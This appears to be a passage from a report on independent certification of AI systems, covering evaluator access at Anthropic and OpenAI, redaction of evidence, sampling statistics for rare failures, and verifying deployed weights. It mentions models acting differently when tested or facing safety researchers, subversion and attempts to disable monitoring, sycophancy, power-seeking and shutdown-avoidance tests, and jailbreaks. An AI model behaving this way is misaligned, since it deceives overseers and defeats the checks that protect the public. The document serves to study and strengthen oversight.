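| Evaluator | Access | Duration | Who sets the questions | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | Enough to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | One review, after which Anthropic may widen the access | A narrow scope fixed in advance | Anything, since Anthropic must approve publication |
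| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Internal tools and systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No end date reported | METR | Information in narrow categories defined in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Four months | Four claims set out in the agreement | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
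| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training runs | No end date reported | Mainly the needs of OpenAI's researchers | No terms reported |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No end date reported | METR, within that run | Confidential information, under OpenAI's usual practice |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request; all results on internal-only models |

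The six METR staff at Anthropic have the widest access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, and they may say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified. But according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves the team with fewer colleagues who could catch its mistakes.

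Goodfire's arrangement is the furthest from certification. The company studies what happens inside AI models, and it will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks like contract work. The work could still make the models safer, but it would give a relying party no verdict to rely on.

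Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is allowed to publish results only on released models. If it found deception in the internal model and none in the released ones, the public would see only the favourable results. Customers might lose little if OpenAI fixed the fault before release, but staff and bystanders would have had no warning about a model already in use.

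### How close OpenAI came to "employee-like access"

Transluce, a party to one of the agreements, says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It may ask for more access as the work goes on, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Boise State Public Radio quotes Von Arx as saying that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. After OpenAI's recent dismissals, an employee with a complaint might well keep quiet.

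Apollo also needs a formal attestation from OpenAI before it can publish what an employee told it, unless it can establish the fact independently. If an engineer mentions a second log of suspicious behaviour, Apollo can ask for it, but OpenAI may withhold it for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. If OpenAI also declines the attestation, Apollo must leave out the engineer's statement, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

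METR got less than it had asked for. In October, it published a proposal asking for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, found that OpenAI had conceded in a footnote to its announcement that the assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed.

OpenAI defends the agreements as pilots in a field without standards. It told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. Its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists source code, model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems among the resources it will share according to the needs of each evaluation. That is far more than outside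 testers used to get. The announcement ties the programme to the White House Accord, but thezvi points out that it does not mention Altman's pledge.

The November terms fall short of that pledge. How much this matters depends on the question each assessor has to answer. Transluce can judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests without reading Slack. The missing access is a serious problem for Apollo, which has to assess whether any model has attempted subversion during internal use, because the only trace of an attempt might be a remark in a chat between employees.

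### Conclusions without their evidence

METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published its report on AI research at the company on 5 November. The report is a good test of how readers can use a conclusion when the evidence for it stays secret.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It saw no major obstacle to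 further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, includes METR's warning that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. METR also said that much of the withheld evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together.

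Of the three main findings, the one about benchmarks is the best supported, because METR published a figure with its margin of error, and an earlier system card from Anthropic had given a similar figure of 1.7. But METR's higher number depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, remarks that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

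The share due to AI is harder to judge. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Readers can follow that reasoning. The claim about obstacles is the hardest to check because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so readers have nothing to examine.

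McCandlish, who has seen the hidden data, wrote in a post printed by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement counts for less because the finding was not purely embarrassing to Anthropic. It was awkward because Amodei had just called for a slowdown, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like rapid progress.

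A reader who cannot see the evidence can only be as sure of METR's conclusion as her trust in METR allows. Suppose she starts undecided and thinks METR gets questions of this kind right four times out of five. After reading the conclusion, she should be about 80 percent sure, however strong the hidden evidence is. If a second, equally reliable reviewer saw the same evidence and agreed, she could be about 94 percent sure, provided the two reviewers were not prone to the same mistakes. A second reviewer can therefore make readers considerably more confident even if the public never sees the evidence.

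Under these conditions, a regulator would have ample reason to demand the full evidence from Anthropic, but a much weaker basis for ordering the company to stop, because the company could dispute every point and the public could check almost none of them.

Redaction causes a further problem when a certifier refuses a certificate, because the developer has seen all the evidence and can choose which parts the public sees. It could remove the proof that Lark's safeguards failed and then complain that the refusal was unsupported. Apollo's agreement bans redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but the ban helps only if someone can tell why a passage was removed. A stricter rule would let the certifier show the removed passages to whoever hears the appeal, and stop the developer from citing the gaps in its own defence.

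### The reasons for secrecy

Developers have the strongest case for secrecy where publication would help someone do harm, as with a working jailbreak or details that would help with a biological weapon. Most of the reason to hide a jailbreak is gone once the developer has fixed the fault it exploits, so redactions of jailbreaks can have an expiry date.

Trade secrets are harder to weigh. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, though according to Clubic it generally tries to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. A rival could profit from a leak, but a source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. For example, if Anthropic had discovered a way to train models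 twice as fast, the method would be a valuable secret, but METR would need to know about it to assess the risk.

McCandlish argues that the details could help others to speed up, which treats commercial secrecy as a safety measure. This may be correct, but the argument is more persuasive the more dangerous the discovery is, so the public would learn least about the developments it has most reason to worry about. It is also a reason to hide the method from rivals, but not from a government examiner or a second reviewer bound by the same confidentiality.

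Legal privilege protects what a company and its lawyers say to each other, so that the company can seek honest advice. An evaluator seldom needs that advice, but if a company asks its lawyers to lead the investigation of every serious incident, much of the written record also becomes privileged. A contract could address this by guaranteeing the evaluator the underlying logs and access to the engineers involved. Customer data is simpler to handle, because an evaluator can usually work with transcripts after the company has removed names and other identifying details.

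How much readers need to know also varies. Someone choosing a chatbot for an office can manage with a short statement of what the certifier tested. A rival developer that has to delay its own release because of the verdict has good reason to ask for the grounds for it, and so does a legislator who wants to know whether AI research is running out of control.

### Saying what is missing

An evaluator that cannot publish everything can still disclose that the company removed material and say whether it mattered. METR did this in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, an early example of the practice. Anthropic let METR read the five passages it had redacted, and METR commented on each. METR thought that one of the four passages labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and that a redaction made for "public safety reasons" was partly about operational security.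 With a reservation about one passage, it judged that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. Readers could therefore learn that the published text was a fair basis for judgement without seeing the redacted material.

The method worked well because the missing passages hardly mattered. In the acceleration report, however, they mattered a great deal, and METR could only say so and include a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss. The table is useful because it shows readers how much evidence is missing, but it does not supply that evidence.

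OpenAI's terms have moved towards letting evaluators disclose how its restrictions affect their conclusions. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers worked under escort, on devices that never left the premises, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. According to CNA, the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers could not tell whether the summary was complete. Under the November agreements, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce can say so if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its own.

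Reports can leave out information without marking it as redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no marked redactions to comment on, but Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details. Evaluators can also choose to hold back. METR and Redwood told Reuters that, when writing up the Hugging Face breach, they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They edited the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and said that nothing important to their conclusions was lost apart from OpenAI's redactions. They were open about this, but sentences softened by an evaluator are not marked in a report as redactions are.

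Saying that a redaction matters also doesn't tell readers whether the redacted evidence counted for or against the system. A certifier could give two verdicts, one on the published evidence and one on everything it saw. For Lark 2, it might write that the public results were inconclusive and that the full results showed a failure. This would show readers how much of the refusal they are taking on trust, without revealing any technique. The developer might object that even the direction of the evidence is confidential, but withholding that would in effect let the developer keep the verdict secret.

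Someone other than the developer should also be able to read the full text. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions there. The committee is independent of the company's management and can ask difficult questions. But it belongs to the foundation behind the company being examined, so a rival or a sceptical government would probably want the findings to go to a regulator or a court too.

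## Sampling the system's behaviour

Even with full access and freedom to publish, a certifier can observe very little of what a system will do. Lark 2's customers might have ten million conversations with it in the first month, and the certifier has to decide before the first one. A model's output is also partly random, so it may refuse a request one day and answer it the next. The certifier therefore has to test a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on assumptions that often don't hold for AI systems.

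### Population, sampling rule and failure

The population is everything the conclusion covers, such as all conversations customers will have with the public version of Lark 2 over the next six months. The sampling rule determines how the certifier picks cases from the population. Under simple random sampling, every conversation has the same chance of being picked. The certifier also has to define a failure precisely enough that two people reading the same transcript would agree on whether it contains one.

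These choices can decide the verdict. Most customers never ask Lark for help with a break-in, so its failure rate will look tiny across all conversations and much higher across conversations with would-be intruders. The rate also depends on whether failures are counted per conversation or per customer. If Lark gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation out of 1,000, a customer who has 500 conversations a year has a 39 percent chance of getting such advice at least once. A developer would probably rather quote the rate per conversation, while a consumer group would probably prefer the rate per customer.

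### What a clean run of tests can show

Suppose Lark fails in an unknown fraction p of conversations. The certifier tests n random conversations and finds no failure. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so if the conversations are independent, all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The certifier wants the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run. By convention, it rules out any p that would make a clean run less than 5 percent likely, so the upper limit solves

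(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* applies the same rule to a factory example. If 300 products all pass a vibration test, the manufacturer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent are defective.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
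|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Even a system that passes three million trials without a failure could fail a thousand times in a billion uses, and people query language models billions of times a day.

The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is. If Lark's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, only about 5 percent of tests with 3,000 conversations would show no failures. The true rate could be far below the limit, or even zero, so the limit is not an estimate of it.

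A rule that allows no failures in testing can unfairly reject a good product. Suppose the standard requires a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and Lark's true rate is 1 in 10,000. In 3,000 trials, Lark has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once, and the developer could reasonably call the refusal bad luck. If the certifier instead runs about 4,750 trials and allows one failure, the public gets the same protection, and the chance of wrongly refusing Lark drops to about 8 percent. The certifier and developer should agree on such a plan before testing, because afterwards each will prefer the plan that favours it.

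The same reasoning shows how limited Lark's certificate is. If the standard's 100 harmful requests were a random sample of all the harmful requests people might make, Lark's 2 usable answers would be compatible with a true rate of about 6 percent, above the 5 percent limit. Only a result of 0 or 1 usable answers would have shown with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 5 percent. The certificate is still accurate because it covers only the requests on the list.

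### The older argument about software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure was 1.14 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

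Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They show that an observer who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it just an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. If Lark has had 3,000 clean conversations, such an observer would see an even chance that the next 3,000 will all be clean, and about a 0.3 percent chance that the next million will be.

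An observer who already trusts the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier trust. In one of their examples, the goal is an even chance of running a million hours without failure, and the test lasts only a thousand hours. To conclude that the program meets this goal, an observer has to believe it almost completely before the test begins. This is a serious difficulty when a release is contested, because a developer that trusts its training methods and a rival that does not can see the same failure-free test, agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about the product.

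Littlewood and Strigini also considered mathematical proofs, the record of the company's earlier products and the use of several independently written versions of a program. They concluded that combining such evidence might justify certifying slightly better reliability, but nowhere near one failure in a billion hours. Given this limit, aviation regulators judged whether the makers had followed good practice. British nuclear regulators assumed in their guidelines that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms.

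Ashmore (2014) replied in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Chatbots may be another such case for moderately low failure rates, because it is cheap to run many copies at once. If a simulated conversation takes a minute, 5,000 copies can finish 3 million conversations in ten hours. They would need more than a year to finish 3 billion, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. A certifier can therefore hope to show a failure rate of 1 in a million, if someone pays for the computing and someone can judge the answers. That may be good enough for rude replies, but it would be poor protection against a failure that could kill thousands of people.

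### Inspecting a finite set of records

A certifier that reads logs has a different task. The records already exist, and the question is whether any of them are bad. Suppose Lark's developer hands over N records, d of them show a serious incident, and the certifier reads n at random. Each bad record escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N, so all d escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If β is the chance of missing all of them that the certifier is willing to accept, then

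n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)).

If 10 of 1,000 records are bad and β = 0.05, the certifier has to read about 259 records to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad one.

Nuclear inspectors use this formula when they check whether a country has diverted material that it declared for peaceful use. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, start from it and describe their methods as consistent with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The formula is an approximation, but a safe one. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, find that it never asks for more than three items too many in the cases that matter to the IAEA. For the 1,000 records, the exact answer is 258. (Election observers also rely on random samples when they project a result from a selection of polling stations,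 though they are estimating a total.)

Inspectors set d to the number of containers a country would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* points out that even this number is uncertain, because containers hold different amounts. A certifier of AI systems has no such physical quantity from which to calculate d. Ten rude answers may be tolerable, but one attempt by a model to disable its monitoring may not be. If one bad record matters, d is 1, and the certifier has to read 950 of the 1,000 records for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

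In the earlier example, three evaluators could read about 4,200 of 100,000 transcripts in six weeks. If about 70 of the 100,000 were bad, the evaluators would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. That chance would fall to about 35 percent if 10 were bad, and to about 4 percent if only one was. If the evaluators found nothing, an honest report would give these figures alongside that result.

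Readers also miss some bad records. If the certifier recognises only half of the bad records it reads, the probability of detection with 259 records falls from 95 to 75 percent, and the certifier would have to read about 518 to get back to 95 percent. Lu and colleagues deal with a similar problem by measuring many items with a quick instrument and a smaller number with a more accurate one. A certifier could likewise run an automatic monitor over every transcript and have experts read a random sample, including transcripts the monitor passed. The calculation also assumes that the developer handed over every record and could not predict which ones the certifier would read.

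### Four assumptions that AI strains

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent. A certifier that asks 30 questions 100 times each has run 3,000 trials but has learned about only 30 questions. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a separate model write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful questions, without any attempt at a jailbreak. Rewording one question raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Failures in real use also cluster. If one customer finds a phrase that gets a harmful answer and posts it online, thousands of others may use it the next day.

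The tests also have to resemble real use. UK AISI collected 3,152 questions from about 750 people who were trying to find out whether they were talking to an AI. When the situation was ambiguous, only 31 percent asked directly. People's questions varied far more than machine-written ones, so a test built on machine-written questions would have underestimated the range of questions customers ask. A certifier might solve this by sampling real conversations, but OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get them because they are private.

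The system must not change during the test. If it fails and the developer repairs it, the repaired version is a new system with no test record. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and the certifier can rule this out only by running the system for a long time again. In test data from a command and control system, engineers ran the program for nearly 12 times as long, but its reliability improved by a factor of less than 4 because they had already found the most frequent faults.

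Retesting can also help a bad system pass, much as shopping among certifiers can. Suppose Lark fails once in 1,000 conversations, and the developer makes a useless change after every failed test and asks for another 3,000 trials. Each attempt has about a 5 percent chance of showing no failures, so the developer has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The certifier should publish the number of attempts. Even a legitimate pass applies only to the version tested, and developers often change a system afterwards.

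Finally, no one can read 3 million conversations, so certifiers use other models as judges to recognise failures. If the judge misses half of all failures, n trials with no detected failures support an upper limit on the failure rate no lower than 6/n. If it wrongly flags 1 good conversation in 10,000, people have to read 300 false alarms. Angell and colleagues add that a capable enough misaligned system could behave harmfully in ways that the judge fails to notice. The number of missed failures would then depend on the system being tested.

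### Behaviour that differs under test

If a model behaves differently in tests than with customers, a larger sample does not help, because the certifier only measures the test behaviour more precisely.

In August 2026 Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, which gives evidence that models respond to who they think the user is. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The models then did four tasks whose right answers didn't depend on the user, such as grading another answer or estimating their chance of solving a hard problem. With the well-known AI figures, the models were on average 1.5 percentage points less confident of solving the problem and graded 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale.

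These shifts are small, and Zhong and colleagues do not consider them obviously harmful so far. But the effects were much larger for a few people, most of them safety researchers. With one of these researchers, 22 of 24 models from several companies reported lower confidence in their own behaviour than they did with ordinary users. The newest Claude and GPT models almost never mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, so a certifier reading that reasoning would probably miss the effect. Many alignment tests use invented names and companies, so if a model treats real and important people differently, these tests may not show how it behaves towards them.

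OpenAI has tried to make tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), its researchers replay earlier customer conversations with a new model in place of the old one and count how often the new model misbehaves. After release, they compare the results with the same count on real traffic. In a study of GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less frequent in 92 percent of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54 percent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. In the simulation, models also showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

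The forecasts are useful but rough. GMagazine reports that they were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and by a factor of about 10 at worst. It adds that, across all types of misbehaviour, their advantage over assuming the old rate would continue was less clear. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that forecasts from 100,000 public conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. A certifier without access to customer data could therefore still make a reasonable estimate of how often the more common failures occur.

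Replayed conversations come from customers using the old model, so they don't include the new requests people will make if the new model can do things the old one could not. The check after release is also useful in disputes, because a developer will find it harder to dismiss a certifier's forecast if the certifier has published its earlier forecasts and they were accurate for several releases in a row.

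### Random tests and deliberate attacks

AISI found its jailbreak for GPT-5.5 by searching for one rather than by sampling customer conversations. If OpenAI had checked 3,000 random conversations and found no failures, that result could also have been correct, because few customers would have found the jailbreak by chance.

Random sampling estimates how often something goes wrong in ordinary use. It suits harms that nobody intends, such as bad medical advice or a coding assistant that deletes the wrong files. Deliberate search can show that a fault exists. This matters most when someone wants to cause harm, because an intruder will not choose questions at random. But the search gives no failure rate. If experts get 1 success in 500 attempts, they have not shown that Lark fails 1 time in 500, since each attempt builds on the last and none is typical of customer use. The 3/n rule does not apply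 either if 200 hours of attacks find nothing, so the certifier can report only the attackers' skill, the time they spent and the methods they tried.

The losing side can also object to the result of each method. A developer can say that the attackers found something too rare to matter, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) agree in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can turn up behaviour that would never occur in practice. A critic can reply that a search may also miss a fault because the attackers looked in the wrong place. The rarity of a fault may also matter little if anyone can copy the attack that exposes it. The developer's objection is therefore weak when the claim is about safeguards against misuse, unless the attack needs rare skills or access. It is much stronger against a refusal to certify based on an odd answer that a tester needed hundreds of unnatural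 prompts to provoke.

A certificate that covers both accidents and misuse needs both kinds of test, with the results reported separately. If the results were combined, a developer could hide 3 successful attacks among 10,000 harmless conversations and report a failure rate of 0.03 percent.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to predict failures that a small test would miss. An ordinary test records only whether a model gave a harmful answer, so they estimated how likely each question was to produce one, even when the model refused. If a question has a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the model will usually pass a single test on it, but it is closer to failing than if the chance were 1 in 10 million.

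They then looked at how the most dangerous question gets worse as the number of questions grows. If p is the probability of a harmful answer, they found that −ln p for the riskiest questions tends to fall by a constant factor each time the number of questions rises tenfold. In the following invented example, it halves each time:

| Number of questions | −ln p for the riskiest question | Chance that it produces a harmful answer |
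|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A certifier who stopped at 1,000 questions would probably have seen no harmful answers. The forecast is that 100,000 questions would probably include one that draws a harmful answer about once in seven attempts. Jones and colleagues made this forecast by taking a further logarithm, fitting a straight line to the ten highest-risk questions, and extending it.

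To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how risky the riskiest question would be among 10,000 to 90,000. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a revealing keyword in it, which takes much less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings for the riskiest question, 72 percent were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very poor.

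Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The method underestimated it in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the questions. Jones and colleagues also tried a less hostile setting, in which 100,000 different sets of instructions told a model to act in roles such as a medical or sales assistant. They forecast how likely the worst instructions were to make the model choose options that gained it power or kept it from being shut down. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, the tests used multiple-choice questions and may not reflect what a model does in ordinary work.

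Jones and colleagues assumed that customers would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, only more of them. They did not study attackers who learn from failure. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test, but going from a thousand questions to a billion is a millionfold increase. They think the trend line could be extended further, but nobody has checked whether it holds there.

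Angell and colleagues later removed one of the shortcuts by estimating the chance of any harmful answer. They make an altered copy of the model that misbehaves often, sample from it, and correct for the alteration. Suppose the real model answers a question harmfully 1 time in 10,000 and the altered copy 1 time in 5. If each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the copy as from the real model, the certifier counts it as 1/2,000 of a failure. The average is then 1/5 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is the real model's rate. The certifier needs hundreds of samples instead of the many thousands that direct testing would need. On their benchmarks, the method matched direct testing with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

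Angell and colleagues also showed why a single answer per question is a poor test. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions on a single attempt, but to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. An attacker can keep asking, so a safeguard that works 999 times in 1,000 may not stop them for long. The method needs the model's weights, so a certifier with access only to the public product cannot use it. The study also left out models that reason before answering and conversations with more than one turn, though many people now use AI in these ways.

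*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers still rarer events, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps, much as six steps with a 1 in 10 chance each make up a 1 in a million event. The paper also proposes a way of scoring forecasts that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. A certifier would want this because an underestimate exposes the public to a failure, while an overestimate prevents the developer from releasing the system.

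A forecast alone is a weak reason to refuse a certificate, because the developer can point out that the failure has not happened and that such forecasts are sometimes wrong by a large factor. A forecast is a better reason to demand more tests or to limit how widely the developer may offer the system at first. Jones and colleagues suggest also applying their method to live use to predict how much longer a system can run at low risk. A certifier could then issue a certificate for the first ten million conversations, for example, and extend it if the riskiest conversations stayed well below the agreed limit.

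## Checking that the released system is the certified one

A certificate for Lark 2's first ten million conversations is of little use if customers are talking to a different system. Lark's certifier relied on the developer's statement that customers would receive the tested settings. Verification here means checking, without relying on the developer's word, that the certifier ran the stated test on the stated system and that customers receive that same system.

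A model's name does not show whether the released system is the certified one, because a developer can change a model without renaming it. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually flattering, and the company withdrew it within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the model kept its name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

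### A fingerprint of the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single number in the weights gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. The certifier computes the hash of Lark's weights before the test and prints it in the annex to the certificate. Anyone who has the weights later can repeat the calculation, which takes very little computation.

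If the weights are public, users can check their own copy. But Lark's customers use the model over the internet and never see the file, so they have to trust that the developer loaded the certified one. The certifier has a similar problem during the test if the developer runs the model on its own machines, because the developer could hash one file and use another to answer the questions.

A hash can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. The compressed file has a new hash even if the model behaves almost exactly as before.

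### A test run inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign an attestation, a statement containing a hash of the software in the enclave. Outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

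Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves for both parts of verification:

1. A new enclave starts and issues an attestation. The developer and the certifier each check that it is running the software they agreed on.
2. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the certifier sends its encrypted questions and scoring program. Neither sees the other's material.
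3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the weights and the test to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
4. After release, the developer serves customers from another enclave, which refuses to load weights with a different hash. It signs each answer, so customers can check which model produced it.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on ordinary processors rented from Amazon. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a model of the same size on a GPU that supports enclaves. The enclave slowed the model's output by about 3 percent when it handled 64 requests at once, and by 15 percent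 when it handled one.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They tested it in an enclave, using questions about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had ever processed. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

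Both evaluators still had to trust Google. Removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything that ran. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its source code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google employees also co-wrote the paper. The experiment is good evidence that a developer and an evaluator can keep their secrets from each other, but it would not reassure someone who suspects Google of cheating. It also did not cover what Google's customers receive, because the enclave existed only for the test.

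Larger models need many GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the direct links between NVIDIA's H100 GPUs are unprotected, but the newer Blackwell generation encrypts them (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Trask and colleagues still list clusters of many machines as future work, and they found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing power. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to run large models entirely inside enclaves.

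Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attack. In 2025 researchers extracted secrets from enclaves by inserting a device between a computer's memory and the slots that hold it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that guarded data centres resist such attacks better, because the attacker needs physical access. But the guards don't help if they work for the developer under suspicion.

### A zero-knowledge proof

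A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. A developer can use one to show that weights with a given hash produce a given answer to a given question, without anyone having to trust a chip manufacturer.

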